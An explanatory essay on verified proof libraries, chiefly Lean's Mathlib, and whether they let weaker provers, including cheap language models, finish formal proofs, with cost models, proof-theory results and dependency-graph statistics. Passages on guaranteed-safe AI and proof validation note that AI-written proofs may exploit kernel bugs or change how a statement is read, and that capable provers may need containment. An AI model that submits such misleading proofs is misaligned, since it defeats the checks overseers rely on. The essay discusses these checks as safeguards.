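# Verified libraries as a way to bring formal proofs within reach of weaker provers

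## Proof assistants, libraries and the argument for building them once

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language so that a machine can check every step. Examples include Lean, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to settle whether a long argument is correct, and engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. Formal proofs take a lot of work, and the hardest need experts or the strongest AI systems available. One proposal to reduce this work is to put that effort into a shared library once, then let cheaper and less capable provers build on it. A prover here can be a person, a language model or a search program that writes proofs.

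### A theorem that cites a library

Lean began in 2013 at Microsoft, where Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version as a tool for proving that programs are correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lean's main library, Mathlib, has since grown to nearly two million lines of formalized mathematics, by the Lean project's own count. A very small theorem is enough to show how the two fit together:

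```lean
import Mathlib

theorem prime_above_million : ∃ p : ℕ, 1000000 ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes 1000000
```

The top line loads the library. The text between the colon and `:=` is the statement that there is a natural number p that is at least a million and is prime. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which here is a single citation of the lemma `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`. A lemma is a statement that somebody has already proved and that later proofs can cite by name. This one is Euclid's theorem in the form "for every n there is a prime no smaller than n", and setting n to 1000000 proves the new theorem. `Nat.Prime` is a definition that fixes what "prime" means in every statement that uses it.

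Without the lemma, the prover would have to redo Euclid's argument. If the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 were at most n, it would divide n!, so it would also divide 1, which no prime does. Each of those steps rests on further lemmas about factorials and divisibility, which somebody also had to prove. None of this is hard for a mathematician, but it gives a prover many more chances to make a mistake than citing one lemma does. Citing the lemma has its own difficulty, since the prover must recall it or find it among a very large number of others.

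### Why the prover's identity drops out

Most people write Lean proofs mainly by calling tactics, which are programs that build part of a proof automatically, rather than by citation alone. Both methods produce a proof term, an expression in Lean's core language. In that language, a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so checking a proof resembles a compiler's check that a function returns an integer. A program called the kernel does this checking and nothing else. Because it checks every tactic's output, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, according to the Lean manual.

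The Rocq manual calls the same separation the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the code that everyone has to trust to be small and well delimited, however complex the rest becomes. As ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?*, this lets anyone extract a finished proof and verify it without trusting the tools that made it easier to write. A participant in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024) put Lean's kernel at a couple of thousand lines of C++.

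Checking also takes little computation. The kernel applies fixed rules to a finished term, whereas the prover had to search for that term among an enormous number of candidates. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* covers every definition and proof in the library, which people spent years writing, in a 5.9-gigabyte export. The official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes and the fastest independent checker in 63 seconds. These are virtual times, which the Lean Kernel Arena computes from instruction counts at six billion instructions a second. Size is only a rough guide to checking time, because a short proof can require a lot of computation. One performance test of 1.2 megabytes takes the official kernel 35.5 seconds.

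This procedure does not depend on who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives this as the reason proof scripts suit language models so well, because a hallucinated proof does no harm if the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The same check applies to the strongest provers. When OpenAI announced its results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, it had formulated them fully in Lean. Computational Complexity reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished.

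If the kernel accepts proofs of the same statement from a cheap model and a frontier model, using the same library and axioms, the two proofs give the same assurance that the statement is true. They may well differ in length, or in how easily somebody can repair them when the library changes.

That equality holds only under conditions set out in *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference. When Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If an imported lemma has a gap in its proof, marked with the placeholder `sorry`, the editor still shows a tick beside the new theorem, and only a listing of the axioms reveals the gap. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or change how Lean interprets the statement. For these, they recommend that a person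 write the statement in a trusted file, build the submitted proof in a sandbox, and replay it through the official kernel, an independent one, or both.

Kernels have had bugs as well. Carneiro (2024) recalls in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its release history, but that some crept into Lean 4 when its developers extended the kernel for speed. He responded by writing a second complete checker in Lean, which can verify all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original. The official kernel now rejects all 97 deliberately invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena suite, while several of the independent checkers accept at least one. Agreement between two kernels is therefore better evidence that a proof is valid than acceptance by either alone. Kernel bugs are no particular argument against weaker provers, since the danger of a proof that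 actively misleads should, if anything, grow with the prover's skill.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and the strength of the proof-writer

How capable a proof-writer has to be matters a good deal to one AI safety programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, including what the modellers are unsure of. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. In one example, the system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help to make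 a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.

A few hundred lines of human-written code can check such a certificate. Producing one is harder, and Dalrymple and colleagues compare the difference to that between recognising a needle and finding it in a haystack. They acknowledge that producing a certificate for even relatively simple properties of software takes "highly specialised cognitive labour". They propose that AI systems do most of this labour at a near-expert level while staying below human-level general capability (below ASL-4 on the scale of AI Safety Levels introduced by the company Anthropic). They picture an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and "is only allowed to grow a library of formal facts".

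The plan has a problem if the proofs need a stronger system than that. The kernel removes the need to trust what such a system writes, but somebody still has to build it, contain it and pay to run it, and it may be one of the systems that the guarantees are meant to restrain. Anything that lowers the capability a proof requires reduces this risk. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that good specifications and scalable verification methods, once they exist, will let developers verify each new AI system at a much lower marginal cost, whereas testing has to start afresh every time.

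### What somebody can build once

"Library" covers several kinds of object, and they save different labour and go wrong in different ways.

A prover who lacks a definition of, say, a probability distribution cannot state a theorem about one, let alone prove it. The kernel checks that a definition is well formed, but it cannot check that the definition captures what its author had in mind.

Later provers can use a lemma from the library without proving it again. Once the kernel has checked the proof, the lemma is guaranteed to hold given the definitions, so nobody needs to read the proof again.

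A tactic saves work on a whole family of proof steps, including ones nobody foresaw. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, Lean's `grind` tactic combines several reasoning engines and still produces ordinary proof terms for the kernel. Because the kernel checks those terms, a faulty tactic can waste time but cannot prove a false statement.

A verified software component is a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a recent case in which a general-purpose AI converted the C compression library zlib to Lean, passed its test suite, and proved that for any input under 2³⁰ bytes, at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Someone who writes a backup program using this library can cite that theorem without reading the library's code. They should still read the theorem closely, because it doesn't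 cover speed or output size, and a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged could satisfy a theorem of the same form.

Modules of a world model would play the same role for a system's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building approximate models out of one another, much as physicists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms, and splitting a large proof obligation into smaller ones for individual components. They acknowledge that some AI components have no formal specification to split along. Another difficulty is that a kernel can check what follows from a model of the human body, but not whether the model is accurate.

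### The argument and its six premises

Put as an argument, the case for building a library once runs as follows.

1. Later proofs reuse the library's items often enough.
2. The library lowers the capability that a proof needs, so that a weaker prover can finish proofs it would otherwise fail.
3. New tasks stay within the library's coverage, meaning that it already defines and develops the concepts that new statements need.
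4. The library's definitions mean what they should.
5. Upkeep costs less than reuse saves.
6. Somebody pays for building and reviewing the library.

If all six hold, experts and the strongest AI systems can do the hard part once, and later proofs and repairs become routine work for cheaper models. Because "weaker" is relative, anyone testing the argument also has to specify the stronger prover.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. If a frontier model cites Mathlib on every line of its proofs but could have written longer proofs without it, this heavy reuse saves labour but is no evidence that a weaker model could do the same work. Much of the usual advocacy supports only premise 1. The Lean project calls building formal proofs from scratch "impractical". The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* says that future researchers can use each new lemma forever, so Lean gets easier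 and faster as more people use it. Both organisations have a stake in Lean (the foundation helps to fund its development), and neither claim is about how weaker provers compare with stronger ones. The Lean presentation comes closer to premise 2, but only with a slogan that better tactics make for more powerful AI.

Premise 2 could also be true but hardly matter if frontier-quality proofs become cheap enough that weaker provers no longer need help. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura observes that the cost of AI-written proofs keeps dropping. He still thinks the choice of proof assistant matters more as AI does more of the work, because people will still need to read definitions, understand statements and build on verified results. This is a good argument for shared definitions but a weaker one for shared lemmas, which a cheap and strong prover could prove again.

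Premise 3 can fail even where much verified material exists. Galois, a verification company, complains in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* of dozens of incompatible formalizations of the programming language C, and of proofs that compose inside one ecosystem but rarely across two. A lemma about one formal version of C is of little use to a project that starts from another. Safety specifications raise a harder problem, since they may require concepts, such as harm, that have no settled definition.

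The kernel does not help with premise 4. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and a proof assistant does only the former. If the definition of `Nat.Prime` mistakenly counted every number as prime, the kernel would still accept the theorem about a million and every other result that depends on the mistake. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, describes a division of labour that depends entirely on the human's specification being right, because the human writes the formal specification, an AI writes the code and the proof, and a small checker decides whether to accept the proof.

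World models also have to be accurate, and their errors compound. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model then satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37 percent, even though the proof is correct.

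The last two premises are about money, and they are in tension with the word "perpetually". A lemma stays true, but its proof script may stop working when Lean or the surrounding library changes, and then somebody has to fix it. Whoever builds and maintains a shared item bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who import it for free. Philanthropy has covered much of that gap for Lean so far. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that, now the project has outgrown a research group, "without this money, it would be impossible to run."

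## When a shared library pays for itself

Whether that money is well spent depends on how many proofs the library ends up supporting. Let F be the cost of building and reviewing the library, c₀ the average cost of a proof without it, and c₁ the average cost of the same proof with it, including the time a prover spends looking for the right lemma. Each proof saves c₀ − c₁, so the library repays its initial cost after F/(c₀ − c₁) proofs. If upkeep costs m a year, the library must support at least m/(c₀ − c₁) proofs a year to cover upkeep alone.

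### An illustrative break-even

As an invented example, suppose a library takes 1,000 hours to build and 200 hours a year to maintain, and cuts a ten-hour proof to two hours. It saves eight hours per proof, so 125 proofs make up for the time spent building it, and another 25 a year make up for the maintenance.

The two results have to be combined. At exactly 25 proofs a year, upkeep uses up the whole saving and the first 1,000 hours are never recovered. At 50 a year, the library saves 400 hours and needs 200 hours of upkeep, so it takes five years and 250 proofs to break even. At 100 a year, it takes 20 months. Both thresholds also depend heavily on c₀ − c₁. If the library cut the ten-hour proof only to eight hours, they would rise to 500 proofs and 100 a year.

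All of these quantities change as AI improves. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the cost of a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Those problems had short answers rather than formal proofs, but proofs are getting cheaper too. If everything in the example took a tenth of the hours, including building and upkeep, the break-even would still be 125 proofs. If only the proofs took a tenth of the hours, because people still had to design and review the library by hand, each proof would save 0.8 hours and the break-even would rise to 1,250. So the more human labour a library still needs, the more cheap AI proofs weaken the financial case for it.

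### Cheaper proofs and newly possible proofs

A model that writes proofs often fails, and whoever runs it pays for the failed attempts too. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. The expected number of attempts, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the model always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start over. So E = 1/p, and the expected cost of reaching the first success is c/p, which Erol and colleagues call the cost-of-pass.

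The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that checking them adds nothing to the cost. The second assumption fits formal proofs unusually well, because kernel checks take so little compute. If checking adds k per attempt, the expected cost becomes (c + k)/p.

When p is zero the cost is infinite, and no budget helps. A library can therefore do two quite different things for a cheap model, as these invented figures show:

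| Task and prover | Price per attempt | Success rate without library | Expected cost | Success rate with library | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, cheap model | $0.10 | 1% | $10 | 20% | $0.50 |
| Easier task, strong model | $2 | 50% | $4 | 80% | $2.50 |
| Harder task, cheap model | $0.10 | 0% | infinite | 5% | $2 |
| Harder task, strong model | $2 | 10% | $20 | 50% | $4 |

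The cheap model could already finish the proof on the easier task, and the library makes it the better value. On the harder task, the cheap model can finish the proof only with the library. Premise 2 requires the library to lower the capability that a proof needs, and it does so only on the harder task.

The break-even formula also becomes meaningless when c₀ is infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by adding a human expert as a fallback and taking the cheapest option that works. Likewise, c₀ here should be the cost of the cheapest prover that can finish the proof without the library, which for the harder task is the strong model at $20.

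Their measurements, on models from 2024 and early 2025, show that which model is cheaper depends on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per correct answer and OpenAI's o1 about $0.019, roughly 400 times as much. But on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the expected cost with a human expert as fallback was $15.33 using the small model and $2.03 using o3-mini. The hope is that a verified library will make more proofs like the addition problems, where the small model is cheaper.

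An average success rate can hide whether a model has any chance of proving a particular theorem. A model that proves 10 percent of a benchmark might have a one-in-ten chance on every theorem, or it might always prove a tenth of them and never the rest. More attempts would help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second. It is also hard to tell a success rate of zero from a small one, since 100 failures in a row are compatible with a rate of about 3 percent. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so its chance of finding a proof is seldom exactly zero. But a success rate of 10⁻¹² is zero for practical purposes, because at one cent an attempt the expected cost of a proof is ten billion dollars.

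### Why lemmas shorten the search

Rates that low arise easily. If a proof has 12 steps with 10 plausible choices at each, and only one sequence works, there are 10¹² sequences to try. If the proof is split into three lemmas of four steps each, each lemma has 10⁴ sequences. The prover can settle the lemmas one at a time, and a mistake in one doesn't ruin the other two, so the total falls to 3 × 10⁴, or 30,000.

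*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under certain assumptions, solving a problem in levels can reduce the search space from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. For example, with ten options at each step and a proof divided into four-step pieces, doubling the length from 12 to 24 steps only doubles the search, to 60,000 sequences. Without the division, the search grows to 10²⁴ sequences.

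Real provers do better than blind guessing, and a proof assistant immediately rejects many bad steps. How much lemmas help depends on the prover's skill. Suppose a weaker prover picks the right step half the time. It completes a 12-step proof once in 4,096 attempts on average. If the proof is split into three four-step lemmas, it completes each one once in 16 attempts, so it needs 48 short attempts, which take about as much work as 16 long ones. The lemmas therefore reduce the work by a factor of 256. A stronger prover that is right nine times in ten needs about 3.5 long attempts without the lemmas and the equivalent of 1.5 with them, a reduction by a factor of only 2.3. In this simple model the weaker prover gains far more, and the argument for building a library once depends on that difference. Only experiments that withhold lemmas from real models can show whether the gap is that wide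 in practice.

A library can help even more because it already contains proofs of the lemmas, so the later prover only has to find the steps that connect them.

### What happens when lemmas are removed

The finished proof in that example used each lemma once and stayed 12 steps long. A lemma that is used repeatedly also shortens the proof, and logicians have worked out how large this effect can be. They call it a cut when a proof establishes A and then uses A as an assumption in proving something else. Lean users write one with the `have` command. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in the standard systems of logic, any proof with cuts can be transformed into one without them. This result, called cut elimination, shows that lemmas are dispensable in principle.

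Proofs get longer without lemmas, because removing a lemma means copying its proof to every place that relied on it. If each of 20 lemmas cites the one before it twice, removing them all leaves about a million copies of the first proof.

Some proofs grow much faster than that. A tower of exponentials is an expression such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power n, and its height is the number of 2s. *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem* (Statman, 1979) and *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) showed that no tower of fixed height bounds the growth. Orevkov constructed a series of formulas whose proofs with cuts grow only linearly. One of these formulas has a proof of at most 253 lines, but a proof by resolution, a standard method of automated proving, needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses.

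*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) sets out and refines a construction that makes the mechanism easier to see. The only assumptions are that 0 is "reachable" and that whenever n is reachable, so is n + 1. The task is to prove that some enormous number N is reachable. Without lemmas, the proof has to apply the second assumption once for every number below N. If it skipped the step from n to n + 1, "reachable" could mean "at most n", and every step in the proof would be true but its conclusion would be false.

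With lemmas, the prover can start with a more useful property. Call x "good" if adding 2ˣ to any reachable number gives another reachable number. Zero is good, because adding 2⁰ is adding 1. If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice adds 2ˣ⁺¹. So "good" obeys the same two rules as "reachable", and the prover can build another property on it in the same way. If x is good, then 2ˣ is reachable, so each layer turns x into 2ˣ. Six layers lead from 0 through 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. The lemma-free proof needs at least 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps.

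*Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) draws the practical lesson from an inference of this kind. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts that its derivation with lemmas fits on a few pages, while a derivation without them could not be written down in the physical universe.

These are worst cases, and ordinary mathematics is far from them. Aryal measured about 143,000 Mathlib proofs and found that 74 percent of the intermediate claims inside them are used exactly once, so naming them saves no length. He counts a claim as worth naming when (u − 1)s > u + 1, where u is the number of uses and s is the size of its proof. This is the break-even formula applied to claims inside a proof, and a claim used once can never satisfy it. Across a whole project, replacing every local lemma with copies of its proof roughly doubles the size of the median Mathlib project. In rare cases,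 a proof grows to more than 2³⁰⁰ times its written size.

The theorems of Statman and Orevkov show that no general method can do without lemmas, and Aryal's figures suggest that lemmas typically shorten proofs only modestly. Neither shows how much lemmas reduce the search for a proof. A claim used only once doesn't shorten the proof, but it may have made the proof possible to find, as in the 12-step example. This could be one reason AI-written proofs contain so many single-use claims. In Aryal's sample of OpenAI's published mathematics, 40 percent of proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib, but he did not test why.

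### Who finds the lemma?

The figure of 30,000 sequences excludes the work of finding the three lemma statements, which somebody had to supply. If that is the hard part of a proof, most of the work is missing from the calculation.

This objection is serious for a prover working alone, but a library mostly shifts the work to its builder, who finds the statement once, and that effort is counted in F. A later prover has to recognise a useful lemma, which is usually easier than inventing one. This helps only with lemmas already in the library, and a theorem that needs a new idea still needs a prover capable of finding it.

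A library builder can also get lemmas from finished proofs. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) describes an algorithm that takes a proof without lemmas, looks for a compact pattern in the terms that the proof substitutes into its assumptions, and constructs lemmas from that pattern. For one series of theorems, the shortest lemma-free proofs have more than 2ⁿ steps, while the length of the algorithm's proofs grows only in proportion to n. The algorithm can help a library builder condense a long proof, but the builder must already have that proof.

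Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, address the objection for provers that learn from examples. They compare two learners trained on the same successful proofs. The first is given every lemma written out in full wherever it occurs, and has to find each copy again. The second learns to reconstruct the shared structure and proves each repeated part once. They guarantee the first learner a success rate of at least 1 − Lε, where L is the average number of decisions in a proof and ε is an error rate per decision.

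In an invented example, ε = 0.001 and a proof has 100 decisions of its own plus a 50-decision argument that it uses 16 times. Written out in full, the proof has 900 decisions, and the guaranteed success rate is 10 percent. If the second learner proves the repeated argument once, it faces 150 decisions. At the same error rate, its guaranteed success rate is 85 percent, minus an allowance for choosing the wrong structure and for the decisions that organise the reuse. When the number of copies grows exponentially, so does the ratio of the number of training proofs that suffice for the first learner to the number that suffice for the second.

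That allowance covers the difficulty of finding lemmas, and Sonoda and colleagues assume it is small. Their result therefore explains why good lemmas are worth the effort, but it doesn't show that a learner will find them. The numbers of examples they compare are sufficient but may be far higher than necessary, and they note that a learner that recognises identical subgoals could avoid this particular handicap. Massive duplication is also uncommon in practice. By Aryal's measure, naming repeated passages could halve the length of only about 2 percent of Mathlib proofs. However, the measure doesn't count general lemmas that a proof applies to different cases, and providing those is much of a library's purpose.

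### More choices at every step

Adding a lemma to a library gives the prover one more thing to try at every step, including the steps where it is useless. A large enough library could make proofs shorter but harder to find.

Suppose a library shortens the 12-step proof to four steps but raises the number of choices at each step from 10 to B. Blind search now covers B⁴ sequences instead of 10¹², so the library reduces the search only if B is below 1,000. Mathlib contains roughly 250,000 proofs, and a prover that considered all of them at each of four steps would face about 4 × 10²¹ sequences, billions of times more than without the library. With that many choices, the library would have to shorten the proof to two steps to make the search smaller.

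No sensible prover searches that way, since most lemmas have conclusions that don't fit the goal and the proof assistant can rule them out immediately. The size of the search depends on how many lemmas the prover actually tries. If a filter adds the 20 most promising lemmas to the original 10 choices, four steps give 30⁴, or 810,000 sequences, which is less than a millionth of the original search.

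The filter can also leave out a lemma the proof needs. If it includes the lemma needed at each of the four steps 80 percent of the time, independently, it includes all four only 41 percent of the time, and in the other cases this search fails however long it runs. The reply to the objection therefore depends on premise selection, which means picking a few useful lemmas from a library. That reply gets weaker if the library fills up with near-duplicates that compete for the same 20 places.

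## The growth and structure of Mathlib

Mathlib is a good place to test premise 1, that later proofs reuse a library's items often enough. People have been adding to it since 2017, and every compiled proof contains references to the earlier items it relies on, so anyone can count the reuse.

*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mathlib had 1.9 million lines in August 2025, and *2 million* (van Doorn, 2025) announced that the library had reached two million on 28 October. Kevin Buzzard, who is leading a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, replied that he had heard over 300,000 of those lines were blank. Another user ran two line-counting programs on the files, and both found about 1.25 million lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments.

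Theorem counts are just as uncertain. The Lean community's undated *Mathlib statistics* list 107,386 definitions, 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, August 2026) gives 135,000 definitions, 285,000 theorems and 770 contributors, so the undated figures are probably older.

Lean generates many of these items automatically. If a contributor proves a theorem about multiplication and tags it `to_additive`, Lean generates the matching theorem about addition, and the community's statistics count both. In *Size of lean/mathlib*, Huch (2025) wanted a method that would work for every proof assistant, so he proposed counting keywords such as `theorem` and `def` in the source files. That leaves out instances, which are facts Lean looks up automatically, such as that the integers form a ring. Floris van Doorn objected that one of Mathlib's instances is roughly the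 Heine–Borel theorem, a standard result of analysis.

Counts of declarations, Lean's word for named items of every kind, also differ. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 308,129, while *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept 351,000, although the papers used Mathlib versions of about the same age. Li and colleagues' total rises to 499,732 when all of Lean's internal items are included.

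### Other libraries

| Library | Proof assistant | Lines | Theorems or lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Lean | 2.0 million | 285,000 |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Isabelle | 5.4 million | 325,400 |
| Mizar Mathematical Library | Mizar | 3.7 million | 75,571 |
| Mathematical Components | Rocq | 150,000 | – |

The second row comes from the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics*. The Mizar theorem count comes from a June 2025 message in the mailing-list thread *Size of Mizar/MML*, and Baanen and colleagues give the line counts for Mizar and Mathematical Components.

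The Archive has 2.7 times as many lines as Mathlib but only 14 percent more theorems, though Mathlib's count includes generated theorems. The two libraries also differ in subject matter. About half of the Archive's articles analyse or verify particular algorithms, so Baanen and colleagues suggest that Mizar's is arguably the larger library of mathematics. According to a talk published by the research network EuroProofNet, Isabelle has 92 of the theorems on a well-known list of 100, Lean has 82 and Rocq has 79.

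For reuse, it matters whether the parts of a library work together. In the discussion *Accurate description of `mathlib`'s explosive growth*, which Rute (2021) started, Scott Morrison described having several conversations about how Rocq had topic X and topic Y, but nobody could easily use both at once. Sébastien Gouëzel gave a similar example from Isabelle, whose main library builds topology with one mechanism and algebra with another. As a result, Isabelle has two separate developments of polynomials. Wenda Li explained that they are logically compatible, but anyone who needs both may have to do real work to prove them equivalent.

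The Archive's own figures are consistent with this. Its most widely used entry, on list indexing, is used by 26 of the other 1,023 entries. That count understates reuse in Isabelle, because entries also use the roughly 900,000 lines that come with Isabelle itself. Gouëzel added that computer-science developments, unlike mathematical ones, tend not to build on one another.

Mathlib's maintainers chose a single library whose parts must all fit together because, as Rothgang puts it, any part of mathematics could be useful in combination with any other. Mario Carneiro said in Rute's discussion that he had learned the value of central maintenance from the main library of Metamath, another proof system, which is one file a million lines long. In a single library, though, a change in one area can break proofs in many others.

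### Linear or faster?

Rute had started that discussion to find a more accurate phrase than "explosive growth" for a paper, and settled on saying that Mathlib had nearly doubled in size each year for four years. Johan Commelin replied that growth had surged during the second wave of Covid and now looked "quite linear". Two months later, in *mathlib growth*, Commelin (2021) noted that the number of contributors was rising but the number of lines added each month was not. Van Doorn thought the number of commits (batches of changes) was still increasing, perhaps because each had become smaller.

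The later totals rule out continued doubling. Four more doublings after October 2021 would have ended at two million lines only if Mathlib had started from 125,000, which is five months' growth at the 25,000 lines a month that Commelin used as an example. Mathlib grew by an average of about 21,000 lines a month over its first eight years, so roughly linear growth with a slow start fits much better. The counting methods behind the 2026 figures are too inconsistent to show whether growth has sped up since.

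Line counts do not reflect much of the work on Mathlib. One change to the definition of a group added 634 lines and removed 465, so the library grew by only 169 lines after more than a thousand lines of edits.

### What the dependency graph counts

Li and colleagues used the program jixia to extract the dependencies of each declaration in Mathlib as of 2 February 2026. Their graph links declaration A to declaration B whenever B's name appears in the compiled form of A. For example, a theorem that no natural number is less than itself links to the lemma that proves it, the definition behind the `<` sign, and the instance that defines `<` for natural numbers.

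The full graph has 8.4 million links, or about 27 per declaration. Kurgan and colleagues wrote a different extractor with its own filters and found 9.3 million links, also about 27 per declaration, so the density doesn't depend much on the tool. The finer details deserve a little caution because Li and colleagues had AI generate much of their analysis code, and in one place they give the dataset as 317,655 declarations instead of 308,129.

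Lean inserts most of the links automatically. To interpret a + 0 = a, for example, it has to determine which addition and which zero the author means, and it adds references to both. Li and colleagues attribute 74.2 percent of all links to this process. The remaining 2.2 million are explicit references, about seven per declaration, so using the total of 8.4 million to measure deliberate reuse would overstate it almost fourfold.

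The most-cited declarations are part of the same machinery. `OfNat.ofNat`, which gives numerals their meaning, ranks first with 89,936 citations, and `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself, ranks second with 69,580. Mathematical concepts rank lower, with categories at 44,487, the real numbers at 26,637 and topological spaces at 25,310. The Chinese remainder theorem is not in the top 100. Four theorems about equality and rewriting receive about one in seven citations of theorems.

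Li and colleagues also report that 50.9 percent of links cross from one namespace to another. A namespace is the first part of an item's name, such as `Nat` in `Nat.Prime`. They could not classify another 29.9 percent of links because they lacked data on which file an item came from. Of the links they could classify, 73 percent cross namespaces. The most links, 38,042, are between algebraic geometry and category theory, which is the kind of reuse across fields that a single library is meant to allow.

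But there are 3,184 top-level namespaces, far more than there are fields of mathematics. `AnalyticAt` and `DifferentiableAt` are separate namespaces within analysis, and `Eq`, the namespace for equality, appears in two of the ten busiest pairs. The 50.9 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how much one field depends on another.

When one Mathlib file imports another, it directly uses a median of 1.6 percent of the declarations in it. Lean imports whole files, so a file that needs two of another file's 50 declarations receives all 50, and a different file may need a different two. 92.2 percent of the dependencies between files run through chains of imports, so a file may import another mainly for the files that the second one imports. The low percentage is weak evidence about the value of the unused declarations, but it does show how much a prover has to ignore. Huch reports in *Structure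 in Theorem Proving* that material in the Archive of Formal Proofs is also getting harder to find as the Archive grows.

### Definitions carry most of the reuse

The count looks quite different for theorems and for definitions:

| Kind of declaration | Number | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 243,725 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Definition | 48,664 | 4 | 58 |
| Inductive type (such as the natural numbers) | 3,813 | 31 | 273 |

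Of the 7.5 million links that start from a theorem, only 18 percent lead to another theorem. Nearly all the others lead to definitions, abbreviations and types. More than half of all links in the graph (56 percent) come from an item's statement, including those that its proof repeats. A large part of what Mathlib supplies is therefore the vocabulary that later authors need to state their theorems. Automatic insertion inflates this share, since it mostly adds notation and instances, but the difference between a median of one citation and a median of 31 is large. That difference also means that a wrong definition would affect much more of the library than a redundant lemma.

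Mathlib has 109,088 theorems, or 44.8 percent of the total, that no other declaration cites. At least half of the theorems have no more than one citation, and by Aryal's rule a claim used once cannot save any length. Counting only reuse within Mathlib, premise 1 is false for the typical theorem. It holds on average because the cited theorems are cited an average of about ten times.

Uncited theorems took less effort to produce and are more useful than their lack of citations suggests. Lean generated many of them automatically. In `AddEquiv`, a namespace full of additive copies of multiplicative theorems, 92 percent of theorems have no citations, compared with 15 percent in `AnalyticAt`, where people wrote the lemmas to use in other proofs. Other uncited theorems are the end results that the rest of the library was building toward. The graph also covers only citations within Mathlib, so it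 omits all outside users, including the industrial researchers who relied on Mathlib to verify SampCert, a framework for protecting personal data in published statistics.

A citation count also doesn't measure how much each citation saved. That saving, c₀ − c₁ in the break-even formula, is tiny for the fact that everything equals itself and enormous for the theory of integration. The graph shows that reuse happens on a large scale, but only actual projects can give some idea of the saving.

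### Has growth made new proofs cheaper?

The most often cited case is the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a set of binary vectors with unusually few distinct pairwise sums must lie close to a subgroup. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved it in 2023. Tao and others then formalized the proof using Mathlib in three weeks, according to Rothgang, and finished before the paper was submitted to a journal.

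Rothgang's list of notable projects suggests that formalization now follows new results more quickly. The first landmark on his list, the four colour theorem, was formalized in 2005, almost three decades after the original proof. In 2022 and 2023, two teams finished formalizing new results before the referees had reported on them. This may be because formal proofs take less work as the library they build on grows.

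There are good reasons not to read too much into it. The project took three weeks, but it credits 24 people, so it could have taken up to 72 person-weeks. Two of them, van Doorn and Robert Lewis, had written about how to maintain Mathlib, so the project is a poor test of what less skilled provers can do. People also tend to formalize theorems whose background the library already covers, so a list of successes leaves out the projects that nobody started because too much was missing.

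The formalization of Carleson's theorem, which another team finished in 2025, shows how much work can remain when a library has only part of the background. The theorem states that the Fourier series of a square-integrable function converges to that function at almost every point, and all known proofs are hard. Mathlib already had the integral and the spaces of square-integrable functions, which were enough to state the theorem. These are among its most deeply layered definitions, with chains up to 60 definitions long. To prove a modern generalization of the theorem, 28 contributors still had to write 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new Lean code, about a quarter of the size of the whole Mathematical Components library.

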